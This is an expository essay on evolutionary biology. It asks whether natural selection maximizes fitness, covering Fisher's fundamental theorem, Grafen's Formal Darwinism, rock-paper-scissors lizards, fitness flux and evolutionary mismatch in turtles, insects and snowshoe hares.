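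Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, paired various cheats with a cooperative strain. They put each mixture through several rounds of starvation, spore germination and regrowth, and counted both strains after every starvation and growth phase. Some cheats persisted at high frequency and hardly affected the total population. Others persisted after the whole population crashed. In some mixtures the cheats died out and the cooperators survived, and in others everything died. Since the mixtures went through the same cycle each time, the bacteria themselves caused the collapses.

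Laboratory results don't establish that cheats regularly ruin wild populations, because laboratory strains usually grow on rich food before they starve. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* suggests that growth on poor prey beforehand can reduce or prevent cheating, so cheats may be less common in some natural conditions than in the laboratory. Cooperators can also evolve defenses. According to *The Limits of Our Explanation*, continuous exploitation by one kind of cheat led to the evolution of a cooperative strain that suppressed it, probably by producing an inhibitory substance. Selection can therefore cause a population to collapse or prevent the collapse, depending on which mutants arise in time.

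### Lizards that go round in circles

Grabbers win permanently, but no type of male side-blotched lizard in California does, because each can beat one rival type and loses to the other. Orange-throated males are aggressive and hold large territories. Blue-throated males hold smaller territories and guard their mates. Yellow-throated males look like females, hold no territory and sneak onto other males' territories to mate.

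In *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, Sinervo and Lively (1996) studied these lizards from 1990 to 1995 on a sandstone outcrop 250 metres long. Between 1991 and 1995 they recorded 62 to 127 males and 106 to 189 females a year. They marked the adults, mapped where each lived, and estimated a male's fitness from the females on his home range. If a female's range overlapped with those of several males, they credited each male with a share of her.

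Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. The effects of neighbours fitted this order. In 1993, an orange male had sole access to 1.10 more females for each blue neighbour. In 1992, a yellow male gained sole access to 0.23 females and shared access to another 0.54 for each orange neighbour. Blue males gained shared access to 0.25 females for each yellow neighbour.

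A single cycle is weak evidence, and the weather varied during those years. In *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017) used counts up to 2013 and 14 years of data from three populations that researchers had started with different mixtures of colours. Their estimates confirmed which type beats which, and they attributed the four- to five-year cycles to frequency dependence.

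Climate synchronized the cycles of the separate populations within ten generations. In the fitted model, a population tends to return towards a stable mixture of the three types. The cycles might therefore fade in perfectly constant conditions, and weather and chance may keep them going in the wild.

The genetics differed from what either study assumed. *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) examined a stretch of DNA with two versions, O and B. All 44 orange males had two copies of O, while 42 of 45 blue males and 16 of 20 yellow males had at least one copy of B. No third version set yellow males apart. Corl and colleagues propose that males with a B turn blue if they win a territory and yellow if they don't. Some yellow males do turn blue late in the season, typically when a territory becomes free.

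If that is right, the difference between blue and yellow males is mostly not heritable. When a blue male takes matings from a yellow one, both usually carry B, so the frequency of either version changes little. The cycle of colours is real, but natural selection explains only the part between orange males and the rest.

The lizards are still a problem for MAX-D. A new colour can spread because it does better than the common one, and then lose to another colour that does better still against it, without the males getting any closer to a best type. Birch points out that improvements need not accumulate in a game of rock-paper-scissors, however reliably the better competitor wins each round.

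### Best responses and the streetcar

One way to defend maximization is to judge each organism against the rivals it actually faces. When all the animals grab, each leaves 6 offspring, and a lone restrained animal would leave only 4. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. Birch counts this as a meaningful sense in which organisms can maximize fitness, and thinks MAX-C is attractive mainly because it allows for such cases. But MAX-C therefore implies nothing about how well the population is doing. Each grabber is responding in the best way to the others, even though their mean fitness is at its lowest possible value.

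This defence does not help with sickle-cell anaemia, where most people lack the best genotype whatever their neighbours do. Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" (1996) is meant for such cases. As Birch describes it, an evolving population is like a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before a final one. The temporary stops depend on genetic details, and the population leaves one when a mutant appears that gets around the genetic obstacle. The final stop is a Nash equilibrium, which depends mainly on how well the traits themselves perform.

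Suppose a new allele R protected all its carriers against malaria and never caused anaemia, so that anyone with a copy had a fitness of 1. In a population with a mean fitness of 0.91, copies of R would increase by about 10% per generation while they were rare. Eventually everyone would have a fitness of 1, and the compromise between A and S would have been temporary.

European wall lizards may have left a temporary equilibrium of this kind. *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* (2026) reports that a new combination of traits spread through populations in which several colour types had long coexisted, and removed the alleles for the alternative colours. This shows that a new type can upset a very old equilibrium, but not that the lizards have now reached a final one.

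Whether a streetcar gets that far is an empirical question, because the right mutation has to occur and conditions have to stay the same while it spreads. If malaria disappeared soon after R arose, R's advantage over the population average would drop from 10% to about 1%, and the harmless A would have the same advantage. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, whose work on long-term evolution Birch cites, likewise predict the best outcome only if selection on the trait stays the same throughout the slow passage from one equilibrium to the next. They expect populations in a newly colonized habitat to be near a short-term stop. The theory depends on a constant environment far more than the simple model of one gene does, since that model reaches its peak without new mutations.

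### Grafen's Formal Darwinism

Alan Grafen has tried to put the idea of organisms as maximizers on a firmer mathematical footing, in a project called Formal Darwinism. One half of it is a version of the Price equation,

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) / w̄

in which p is any score that offspring inherit as the average of what their parents pass on, such as an individual's share of copies of some allele. The equation states that the average score rises when individuals with high scores have more offspring. The other half comes from economics and consists of a set of feasible traits and a quantity to maximize, here fitness relative to the population average.

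Two ideas connect the halves. There is "scope for selection" if some possible inherited score would change its average in the next generation, which is so whenever individuals differ in fitness. There is "potential for positive selection" if some feasible trait would be favoured if it were present. Grafen proved four links, which Birch sets out:

1. If every individual has the best feasible trait, there is neither scope nor potential.
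2. If all individuals fall short by the same amount, there is potential but no scope.
3. If individuals differ in fitness, there is scope, and every gene changes in frequency according to its covariance with relative fitness.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best feasible trait.

Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they establish MAX-C, because having neither scope nor potential is not the same as being at a stable equilibrium. The sickle-cell population is stable when S is at 11%, yet it has scope, because people still differ in fitness, and potential, because a trait that gave everyone resistance would spread. If everyone were AS, there would be neither, because nobody would differ in fitness and nobody could do better, but the population would leave that state in a single generation.

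The links do not establish MAX-D either, because they hold both in a population that steadily improves and in a game of rock-paper-scissors, where types replace each other endlessly. Grafen also cannot use the streetcar argument, because the proofs assume no mutation, and without mutation no mutant can end a temporary stop.

Grafen's first proofs also excluded social interaction. Later ones allow it if the quantity maximized is inclusive genetic fitness. Frequency dependence is harder to accommodate. Andy Gardner and John Welch have suggested treating the population's make-up as part of its members' shared environment, but then the best trait may change every time the population does. Birch thinks this may be unavoidable. Grafen concedes that the awkward cases may "call into question the meaning and value of the links". Birch comes to a similar conclusion about Fisher's theorem, which, as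 now interpreted, covers only part of the change in mean fitness.

### What is left of the claim that selection optimizes

If an optimizer must raise mean fitness, natural selection is an optimizer only under restricted conditions. It raises mean fitness in the model of one gene with random mating and fixed fitnesses, and in some models of several genes that act independently. Moran's result shows that this is not guaranteed in general when genes interact, and the example of the grabbers shows that mean fitness can fall even without genetic complications.

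Natural selection counts as an optimizer in many more cases if an optimizer only has to favour the better of the competing candidates. By that standard, even the grabbers' takeover is a success. In sexual species, the candidates have to be alleles, which spread when their carriers are fitter on average. Sickle-cell anaemia shows that this doesn't ensure that the fittest kind of organism takes over, and the lizards show that a series of local wins need not produce lasting improvement.

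Sober and the biologist Steven Orzack proposed assessing one trait at a time. They count selection as a sufficient explanation of a trait if a model with selection alone predicts the outcome about as well as one that adds chance, mutation and other influences. They call the trait locally optimal if it is the fittest of the available variants. The philosopher Rose Novick objects in *One Kind of Adaptationism* that a model can pass this test and still leave out how the winning trait became available. In one of her examples, chance carries a small group through a stretch of low fitness to a better trait, which selection then spreads through the species. A model with selection alone correctly predicts that this trait will win, even though the group could never have reached it without chance.

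Birch would rather use the theory to infer past conditions from present traits. Some traits come close to the best feasible option, and if fitness reaches a maximum only under special conditions, those traits are evidence that such conditions once held. Biologists could then test whether the species' past mating system, or the way it inherited the trait, met those conditions. When a trait now does badly, biologists need to find out how well it did in the old environment before they blame a new one, because sickle-cell anaemia can occur, and cheats can ruin their own colony, in an unchanged environment.

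## Can selection improve a population while its environment worsens?

When the environment changes, mean fitness can fall even though selection is working just as it did before. To judge selection, we then have to separate its effect on fitness from the effect of the new conditions. Ronald Fisher proposed a way to do this in 1930, in what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, but almost everyone misunderstood the theorem for about forty years.

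### What Fisher's theorem measures

Fisher wrote that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, and compared this result to the second law of thermodynamics. Since a variance cannot be negative, most biologists thought he meant that mean fitness never falls, and Moran's example of falling mean fitness seemed to refute him. But Fisher had also argued that the average growth rate of a species must stay close to zero, because a species that kept growing would overrun the world and one that kept shrinking would die out. He can hardly have believed that this rate always rises.

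Price (1972), in *Fisher’s ‘fundamental theorem’ made clear*, argued that Fisher was describing only the part of the change that selection causes, and blamed the long confusion on "incomprehensibility rather than error". Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, divide the total change in mean fitness like this:

Δw̄ = [w̄′(E) − w̄(E)] + [w̄′(E′) − w̄′(E)]

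Here w̄ is the mean fitness of the population before selection and w̄′ is the mean fitness of the next generation. The letter in parentheses shows whether the old environment (E) or the new one (E′) determines fitness. The first bracket is the change due to selection, which compares the two generations in the old environment. The second is the change due to the environment, which compares the same population under the old and new conditions. Fisher often called this second change the "deterioration of the environment" because he expected it to be negative most of the time.

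The theorem concerns only selection's part. For populations with separate generations, Birch gives it as

selection's part = V_A / w̄

where V_A is the additive genetic variance in fitness. To find V_A, one gives each allele a fixed score, chosen so that the sum of an individual's scores predicts its fitness as closely as possible. V_A is the variance of these predictions. Fisher's own version has no division by mean fitness, because he treated time as continuous.

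The division is simple algebra. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) shows that mean fitness is the sum of each allele's frequency multiplied by its score, so it can change when either the frequencies or the scores change. The theorem covers only the change in frequencies, so it cannot be used to predict the scores.

### A gain in the old environment and a loss in the new one

Suppose two asexual types, A and B, are equally common and have fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.8. Mean fitness is 1.00 and the variance in fitness is 0.04, all of it additive because offspring are copies of their parents. One generation later, A makes up 60% of the population and B 40%. In the old environment, the population's mean fitness would be 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04, a gain of 0.04, as the theorem predicts. But suppose the environment now changes and the two fitnesses are swapped.

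| | Mean fitness in the old environment | Mean fitness in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B (no selection) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% A, 40% B (after selection) | 1.04 | 0.96 |

Selection raises mean fitness by 0.04 and the environmental change lowers it by 0.08, so mean fitness falls by 0.04. If the population had stayed half A and half B, its mean fitness would still be 1.00. Selection therefore left the population worse off than it would have been without selection, by favouring the type that was fitter at the time.

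If the environment swaps the fitnesses in every generation, this can go on indefinitely. B is now the better type, so selection brings the population back to half and half and raises mean fitness by another 0.04, to 1.00. The environment then swaps the fitnesses back, which doesn't change the mean fitness of an evenly mixed population. Over the two generations, selection has raised mean fitness by 0.08 and the environment has lowered it by 0.08. The population has shrunk by 4%, because a lineage of either type multiplies by 1.2 in one generation and by 0.8 in the other. After 100 generations, only 13% of the population is left. If every parent had instead produced A and B offspring in equal numbers, selection could not have changed the proportions of the two types from one generation to the next, and the population would have kept its size.

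So selection can favour the better type in every generation and still drive a population towards extinction.

### Why birds don't lay ever larger clutches

In that example, the environment changed for reasons unrelated to A and B. Frank and Slatkin discuss a case in which selection itself causes the deterioration. Many bird populations have considerable additive genetic variance in clutch size, and field studies typically find that larger clutches would mean higher fitness. Average clutch size should therefore increase over time, but apparently it doesn't. Cooke and colleagues had proposed a model to explain this, and Frank and Slatkin showed that the model is an example of Fisher's division.

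In the model, a bird's clutch size depends on the size of its territory and how many eggs it can produce per unit of territory. Territory size depends on how much land there is per bird and how aggressive the bird is compared with the others. If selection makes the average bird 5% more aggressive, it would hold 5% more land and lay 5% more eggs among its parents' neighbours. But its actual neighbours are also 5% more aggressive, and this change in its environment exactly cancels the gain from selection, so it holds no more land and lays no more eggs than its parents did.

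If selection instead makes birds more efficient, the population can grow while mean fitness stays the same. Imagine 100 birds that share 1,000 units of land equally and lay half an egg per unit, so each has 10 units and lays 5 eggs. If efficiency rises by 10%, each bird would lay 5.5 eggs on its old territory. But Frank and Slatkin assume that the number of birds also rises by 10%, which leaves each of the 110 birds with about 9.1 units, enough for 5 eggs at the new rate of 0.55 per unit. Because clutch size hasn't changed, a biologist who recorded only that would wrongly conclude that selection had no effect.

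Fisher thought that improvement by selection and deterioration of the environment were normally in balance, and that the gains from selection appear mainly as a larger population. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, calls this an approximate conservation law, in which competitors that are also improving usually cancel out the gains from selection. The American Society of Naturalists describes a mathematical version by Engen and Sæther (2024). In their theory, mutation, chance and environmental fluctuations lower fitness but also create additive variance in it, which selection can act on even when the population is not changing overall.

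Improvement by selection need not balance environmental deterioration in any particular species. Fisher expected deterioration to be faster than improvement in some species and slower in others.

### Does selection's part deserve its name?

Price showed that the theorem was correct but was disappointed with it, mainly because of its "shifting standard of 'fitness'". Selection always makes a population better at living in the conditions of a moment ago, but both the conditions and what counts as fitness have since changed. Successive improvements therefore need not add up to an improvement by any fixed standard. Price even thought that mean fitness was about as likely to fall under selection as to rise. He would have preferred a theorem about fitness "defined in terms of some fixed standard".

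Birch and the mathematical geneticist Warren Ewens object that the environment's part also contains effects of selection. When half of the animals grab the shared resource, grabbers leave nine offspring and restrained animals seven, for a mean of 8. Selection's part of the next change in mean fitness is +0.125. But the extra grabbers leave less for everyone, and mean fitness falls by 0.25, so the environment's part must be −0.375. Nothing outside the population has changed, and the whole loss is due to the spread of grabbers, which selection caused. Birch concludes that the theorem does not show that selection pushes mean fitness upwards, because selection also has effects outside the part that can never be negative.

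Okasha suggests avoiding this by treating selection's part as the effect it would have in a constant environment. Birch replies that "environment" then has to include the make-up of the population. For example, as the sickle-cell allele S becomes more common, a larger share of its copies end up in people who have two of them. S then does more harm on average, even though malaria and the fitness of each genotype have not changed. Fisher accepted this broad meaning, and it makes some sense for a single allele, whose surroundings include the other alleles in the same body. But selection works by changing how common alleles are, so in cases like this one it cannot act without changing the environment in this broad sense. Birch therefore considers it empty to claim that selection would raise mean fitness if that environment stayed constant.

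Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, defends Fisher by splitting the environment's contribution to the change in mean fitness into two components. One comes from how mating distributes alleles among genotypes, and the other from changes in the genotypes' fitnesses. Grafen argues that neither is an effect of selection.

Grafen illustrates the effect of mating with an example from Ewens and Sabin Lessard. Three genotypes have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 and make up 20%, 40% and 40% of a population. Selection raises the share of the better allele from 40% to 44%, whatever the mating system. Mean fitness rises by 0.007 if the parents mate at random and by 0.022 if they fertilize themselves, but selection contributes 0.011 in both cases. Grafen adds that a switch to self-fertilization can change the average of a trait even when all genotypes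 are equally fit and there is no selection. From the same fact, Ewens concludes more modestly that selection's part is simply what one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom.

Grafen addresses changes in the fitnesses themselves with Darwin's point that selection has no foresight. This year's selection may make life harder next year, but it can act only on current fitnesses. Grafen replies to Price that a new competitor or a mutated disease does change what counts as good design, and that biologists should accept this instead of wishing for a fixed standard.

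The argument about mating is persuasive, since it would be odd to attribute a change to selection when it also happens without selection. The argument about foresight is weaker. Someone who leaves a tap running causes the flood even if they didn't foresee it. Likewise, the spread of grabbers causes the later shortage, although selection could not respond to the shortage in advance. It seems best to say that Fisher's theorem measures the immediate effect of selection, and that selection can also have delayed effects, some of them harmful. This disagreement hardly matters when a drought or cheap candy bars change the environment, because nobody thinks selection caused those changes.

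### Following a moving optimum

Some environments keep changing in one direction. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) applies the theorem to a model of a trait whose best value changes at a constant rate. The trait might be a plant's flowering date in a warming climate.

An individual whose trait is d units from the best value has its fitness reduced by a factor of exp(−d²/2V). V is the width of selection, and a large V means that individuals can be some way off without losing much. In each generation, selection moves the population's average towards the optimum by the lag multiplied by G/V, where the lag is the distance still to go and G is the genetic variance in the trait. If the optimum moves k units per generation, the lag grows until the population moves just as fast:

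lag × G/V = k, so lag = k × V/G

With a speed of 0.05, a width of 20 and a genetic variance of 0.5, the lag is 2 units. This lag lowers the growth rate by 2²/(2 × 20) = 0.10, or about 10% of fitness.

Once the lag is steady, mean fitness stops changing, but selection continues. Each generation, selection adds 0.005 to the growth rate and the movement of the optimum subtracts 0.005. Over 200 generations, the optimum and the population both move ten units. A population that started at the optimum but could not evolve would have lost 92% of its fitness by then. This comparison is a much better measure of what selection has achieved than mean fitness, which has not changed.

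Even so, the average member of the population is always out of date. With a lag of 2 units and a speed of 0.05 units per generation, its trait is the one that would have been best 40 generations earlier. This mismatch persists even while selection is working at full strength, because genetic variance is limited.

Whether the lag is fatal depends on how fast the population could grow if its average were at the optimum. Suppose that this growth rate, r, is 0.2 per generation. A lag of 2 units leaves a growth rate of 0.1, so the population survives. If the optimum moves twice as fast, the lag doubles to 4 units but its cost quadruples to 0.4, and the population shrinks by about 18% per generation. In general, a population declines if

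lag²/(2V) > r

With these numbers, that happens when the lag is more than about 2.8 units, or when the optimum moves faster than about 0.07 units per generation. The population would keep evolving in the right direction until it died out. Halving the genetic variance also doubles the lag, and small populations tend to lose variance by chance, so a decline can speed itself up. (Nothing can die out in Grafen's own model, because there the benefit of less crowding has no limit as numbers fall. The condition above assumes that the growth rate can never exceed r.)

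The model also led Grafen to qualify his defence of Fisher. Selection raises mean fitness both by moving a trait's average and by removing individuals at both extremes. Fisher's theorem leaves out the second effect, so Grafen concludes that it covers only directional selection, the kind that moves the average.

### Adding up the gains

Mean fitness stays the same in a population that keeps pace with a moving optimum, but it also stays the same in one where nothing is happening. Ville Mustonen and Michael Lässig proposed a measure that distinguishes the two in *Fitness flux and ubiquity of adaptive evolution* (2010). Fitness flux adds up the gains from changes in frequency along the population's whole path, each measured by the fitnesses that applied at the time. *Absolute negative mobility in evolution* (2019) gives this version for separate generations:

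Φ = Σ_t Σ_g Δx_t(g) · log W_t(g)

Here Δx_t(g) is the change in the frequency of type g after generation t, and W_t(g) is its fitness in that generation. The flux is positive when types that are fitter at the time become more common. If one allele after another takes over a population, the total flux is the sum of their selective advantages, as *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains. Unlike Fisher's theorem, the flux also includes changes due to chance, which can lower it.

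*Adaptive evolution of molecular phenotypes* (2014) shows that the flux grows in proportion to time when a population keeps adapting to a moving optimum. In the example above, it grows by 0.005 per generation and reaches 1 after 200 generations. *Pervasive adaptation of gene expression in Drosophila* (2015) gives the rule of thumb that adaptation is substantial compared with chance once the average total flux exceeds roughly 1/(2N) in a population of N individuals. A population of 1,000 following the optimum in our example would pass this threshold in one generation.

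Fitness flux is especially useful when two populations evolve in response to each other. According to *Host-Pathogen Coevolution and the Emergence of Broadly Neutralizing Antibodies in Chronic Infections*, the average binding strength between antibodies and viruses can stay at zero either because neither side is under selection or because both are evolving rapidly under equally strong selection. Fitness flux can distinguish these two cases.

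But a population can have a large fitness flux even as it shrinks. In the example of A and B, selection adds about 0.04 to the flux in every generation, for a total of 4 after 100 generations. By then, the population is back to half A and half B and has lost 87% of its members. Fitness flux therefore measures how much adaptation has taken place, even if later adaptation undoes it. It can show that selection was active while fitness stayed constant or fell, but it doesn't provide the fixed standard that Price wanted.

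### Fruit flies and wild plants

Fruit fly populations can adapt to a changing environment within a few generations. In *Direct observation of adaptive tracking on ecological time scales in Drosophila* (2022), Rudman and colleagues followed ten outdoor populations from summer to late fall, a period of about ten generations. They found adaptation in every interval between samples, each one to four generations long. The direction of selection changed repeatedly during the season.

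*Continuously fluctuating selection reveals fine granularity of adaptation* (Bitter et al., 2024) measured allele frequencies every one or two generations from late June to mid-December, about twelve generations in all. Separate populations changed in the same way at the same time, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The main direction of selection shifted even within a single phase, such as the weeks when the populations were growing. Comparing only the first and last samples would have missed most of this, because later changes can cancel earlier ones.

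These experiments show that selection kept responding to the season, but not how much it raised fitness or how much the changing conditions reduced it. In *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*, Shaw, Geyer and colleagues (2026) measured both in three populations of the partridge pea, a wild annual plant, in Minnesota and Iowa. They defined fitness as the number of seeds produced per seed planted. Each year they planted seeds from the same set of experimental crosses as a parental generation that selection had not yet changed. The next year, they planted the offspring of those plants next to a fresh batch of the parental generation. The difference in fitness between the two parental batches is the effect of the environment, because only the year had changed.

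At McCarthy Lake in 2016, the parental generation had a mean fitness of 1.40, and selection raised this to 1.75 under that year's conditions. Conditions were worse in 2017, when a new parental batch had a mean fitness of only 0.85. Selection therefore raised mean fitness by about 0.35, while the change in environment lowered it by about 0.56. The offspring's mean fitness in 2017 was 0.94, slightly higher than the new parental batch's, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

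Shaw and colleagues studied six such pairs of years. Selection's part was positive in all six and statistically clear in five, but considerably smaller than the theorem predicted. The environment's part was generally larger, sometimes dramatically so, and it was positive in some years and negative in others. (The researchers mention that Ewens has questioned the mathematics of the single-gene theorem in *The fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2024). They used a version for traits that depend on many genes.)

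But the two parts rarely added up to the total change, and the remainder was usually larger than the part due to selection. One reason is that families often did well in one year and poorly in the next. In three of the six cases, the offspring did worse than the parental batch growing beside them. At Grey Cloud Dunes in 2017, for example, the offspring produced 2.7 seeds per seed planted, compared with 4.4 for the parental batch. This resembles the example of A and B, in which selection for one year's conditions left the population worse off the next year. But the parental seeds came from hand-pollinated plants in a greenhouse, while the offspring's seeds formed in the field, where some plants pollinate themselves. Inbreeding or poorer seeds may explain some of the difference.

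## What has failed when a well-adapted organism does badly in a new environment?

Baby sea turtles find the sea by crawling towards light, which for most of their history meant light reflected from the water. On a beach with houses behind it, some crawl inland towards the lamps and die. Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, call this a glaringly obvious mismatch. In Fisher's terms, the deaths result from the deterioration of the environment, but that doesn't explain what went wrong in the turtles. They have working eyes and flippers, and they head for light just as their ancestors did.

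### Adaptations and adaptive traits

The hatchlings' attraction to light is an adaptation because selection favoured it in the past, but it is no longer adaptive on a lit beach, where it lowers fitness. A trait can also be adaptive without being an adaptation. A rare mutation that happens to protect an insect against a new pesticide is adaptive on the day farmers first spray, before selection has spread it. Biologists therefore need different evidence to show that a trait is an adaptation than to show that it is adaptive.

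Philosophers draw a similar distinction between having a function and performing it. According to the selected-effect account, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander did much to develop, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Attraction to light has the function of getting turtle hatchlings to the sea, because ancestors that reached the sea this way left more offspring. The trait still has that function in a hatchling under a street lamp, because the lamp doesn't change the hatchling's ancestry, but the trait doesn't perform its function there. Such failure is common even in nature, where hardly any sperm fertilize an egg.

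A mechanism can fail to perform its function without being broken. If a turtle hatchling with damaged eyes misses the sea on a dark beach, most people would call that a malfunction. When a healthy hatchling crawls to a lamp instead, its mechanism is intact, but its surroundings no longer supply what the mechanism needs.

Robert Cummins proposed a rival account in 1975 that ignores history. It defines a part's function as whatever the part contributes to some ability of the larger system that people want to explain. The heart's function is to pump because pumping helps to explain how blood circulates, which William Harvey could work out two centuries before Darwin. This account suits physiology, but it makes failure harder to describe. A heart that cannot pump contributes nothing to circulation, so it is unclear why pumping should still be its function. A defender can answer that hearts normally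 pump, but must then choose which hearts and conditions count as normal.

The choice between these accounts matters for the objection from failure. Anyone who says that the taste for sugar no longer performs its selected-effect function accepts that selection once favoured that taste for some effect, so they can't use the failure as evidence that it didn't. On Cummins's account, the same complaint means only that the taste no longer contributes to something people care about, such as health, and it implies nothing about past selection.

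### How to establish a mismatch

Lloyd, Sober and colleagues define a trait as mismatched to an environment if it does harm there that it did not do in the environment where it evolved. The harm is usually to fitness, but they also count harm to health or well-being. If the trait's effect in the new environment is neutral or happens to be beneficial, there is no mismatch.

Their best-documented example is aquatic insects that lay eggs on solar panels. Horváth and colleagues suspected that the insects find water by its polarized light, meaning light whose waves vibrate mostly in one direction. They measured the light from both surfaces and found that panels polarized it more strongly than water did. When several species were given a choice of surfaces, they preferred the panels. Adding white borders that did not polarize light made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects.

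Lloyd and colleagues list what a well-supported case needs. Support is a matter of degree, and few cases have all of it.

| What to establish | Useful evidence | The solar panel case |
|---|---|---|
| Which population evolved | Clear rules of membership, especially where groups faced different selection | The whole species, as a simplifying assumption |
| The trait T | A measurable property, or several simpler ones that together produce the harm | Attraction to polarized light |
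| Inheritance | Breeding experiments, pedigrees, likeness of parents and offspring | Indirect: a complex trait that is essential for reproduction |
| T's effect in E1 | Geological records, populations that still live in similar conditions, experiments that recreate E1 | Ponds still exist, and the insects need them for their eggs |
| T's effect in E2 | Survival, numbers of offspring, health | Eggs on a panel produce no offspring |
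| The mechanism in each environment | Experiments on the cues or processes that link T to its effects | Measurements of light, choice tests, white borders |

Calling a trait mismatched can take less evidence about E1 than calling it an adaptation, because Lloyd and colleagues count a trait as mismatched even if it was neutral in E1. Birds on remote islands often have no fear of mammals, and die in large numbers when people bring in predators. Fearlessness may once have saved time and energy, or it may have spread by chance because nothing selected against it. To call it an adaptation, biologists must show that it once raised fitness, and how. If it was neutral, selection never favoured it, and we can't use the birds' deaths to judge how good selection's products are.

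Some mismatches persist even when selection has had enough time to act. Plants and many microbes use an enzyme called RuBisCO to take carbon from the air. It evolved before the atmosphere contained much oxygen, and it reacts with oxygen in a harmful way. Organisms have since evolved ways to shield the enzyme and limit the damage, but they still use it. This looks more like a limit on the available variants than a lack of time.

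### Bad luck, bad bets and bad rules

In an earlier version of this account, Lloyd and colleagues give two explanations for an organism that develops badly suited traits. Either something disrupted its development, or a new environment gave misleading cues to a mechanism that used to work. In *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, Bourrat and Griffiths raise what they call a minor disagreement, adding that a mechanism can work normally in the environment that shaped it and still produce badly suited traits in some cases.

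They give the example of a water flea that grows armour when it detects chemical traces of predators. Suppose that an armoured flea leaves 8 offspring in any pool, while an unarmoured one leaves 10 in a safe pool and 2 among predators. (The numbers are made up.) If the traces mean predators 80% of the time, a flea that ignores them leaves on average

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6

so growing armour is much the better rule. But one armoured flea in five ends up in a safe pool, where it would have left 10 offspring without armour. Bourrat and Griffiths say that such a flea loses realized fitness, the number of offspring it actually has, although it followed the rule with the highest expected fitness. They call this a simple developmental mismatch.

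Now suppose that pollution contains the same chemicals, so that only 10% of pools with the traces have predators. An unarmoured flea would leave 9.2 offspring on average, so growing armour has become a bad rule. Bourrat and Griffiths call this an evolutionary developmental mismatch, because selection has not adjusted the rule to the cue's new meaning. The two armoured fleas in safe pools may look identical, so biologists have to know how often the cue was right in the past and how often it is right now to tell the cases apart.

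The distinction also excludes accidents from the theory. If a tree falls on one of two identical animals, the dead one has lower realized fitness, but nobody would call it mismatched. Bourrat and Griffiths count a case as evolutionary mismatch only if expected fitness is lower than in the old environment and the change exceeded the organisms' ability to adapt. In the models they describe, the old environment is an average of past conditions, each weighted by its share of the population's history.

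Bourrat and Griffiths also reject Nathan Cofnas's proposal that a mismatch occurs whenever a changed environment stops a trait from producing its selected effect. Cofnas accepts that such a mismatch can be harmless. For example, mice in a house without cats can't use their ability to escape from cats, but they are better off. Bourrat and Griffiths reply that these mice have no trouble adapting to the house, and that researchers use the idea of mismatch to explain why organisms do badly.

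An organism can do badly even though its traits perform their functions, just as it can do well when they don't. According to one hypothesis about obesity, people and some other animals keep eating until they have had enough protein. If the share of energy that comes from protein falls from 14% to 12.5%, they have to eat 14% more fat and carbohydrate to get the same amount of protein. If that is right, the mechanism still secures enough protein, but it now makes people ill.

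### White hares on brown ground

Snowshoe hares are brown in summer and white in winter. Zimova, Mills and Nowak (2016), in *High fitness costs of climate change-induced camouflage mismatch*, measured what happens when the coat turns white before the snow arrives or stays white after it melts. They put radio collars on 186 hares at two sites in Montana between 2009 and 2012 and tried to find each one weekly. When they found a hare, they estimated how white it was and how much snow lay within ten metres of its resting place. Predators killed 124 of the hares.

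A hare that matched its background had a 0.96 chance of surviving the week, compared with 0.92 at a contrast of 60% and 0.89 at 100%. After four weeks at these rates, 85% of matched hares would still be alive, compared with 63% of those at 100% contrast. However, the data are compatible with anything from a very large effect to almost none. Hares spent less than one week a year, on average, at a contrast of 60% or more.

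Zimova and colleagues then used a model of a nearby population that had been growing by 15% a year. They calculated that if greenhouse gas emissions stay high and the hares don't evolve, more than eight extra weeks of mismatch a year would turn this growth into a 12% annual decline by the end of the century. With lower emissions, the population would roughly hold steady.

These results concern present survival, but other evidence gives good reason to infer that selection favoured the white coat as camouflage. Several kinds of mammals and birds evolved white winter coats or plumage separately, the timing of the moult fits the local snow season, and hares in some mild coastal areas stay brown all winter. It is less certain that selection can now change the moult. Hares at the same site differed widely in when they moulted, but nobody knew how much of this variation was heritable. If none of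 it is, predators can kill the hares that moult at the wrong time every year without any evolutionary change.

In colder places, a white coat may help a hare even when there is no snow. Researchers followed 347 collared hares in the Yukon and found that in autumn, white hares on snowless ground had an 86.5% lower risk of death than brown ones. Winter coats are warmer, and hares that have changed for winter use less energy at rest. When the temperature was between 0 and −10 °C, the white hares spent 17 to 77 fewer minutes a day feeding, which probably gave predators fewer chances to catch them. Only 34 hares died in the three autumns of the study, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. In spring, when the weather was warmer, being white on snowless ground had no clear effect on the risk of death.

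Oli, Kenney and colleagues (2023) studied the same region in *Does coat colour influence survival?*, using records of 4,494 hares from 1977 to 2020. Hares with whiter coats in autumn survived the winter better. Oli and colleagues attribute this to camouflage, which is reasonable because snow covers the ground for most of the period in which they measured survival. Yet autumn coats became less white by about half a percentage point a year. Selection by winter deaths is unlikely to have caused this trend, because it favoured whiter coats. Warmer autumns may have delayed the moult directly. For spring, *Seasonal coat-colour moulting phenology of snowshoe hares in a Yukon boreal forest* reports that the worst mismatch varied from year to year without a clear trend.

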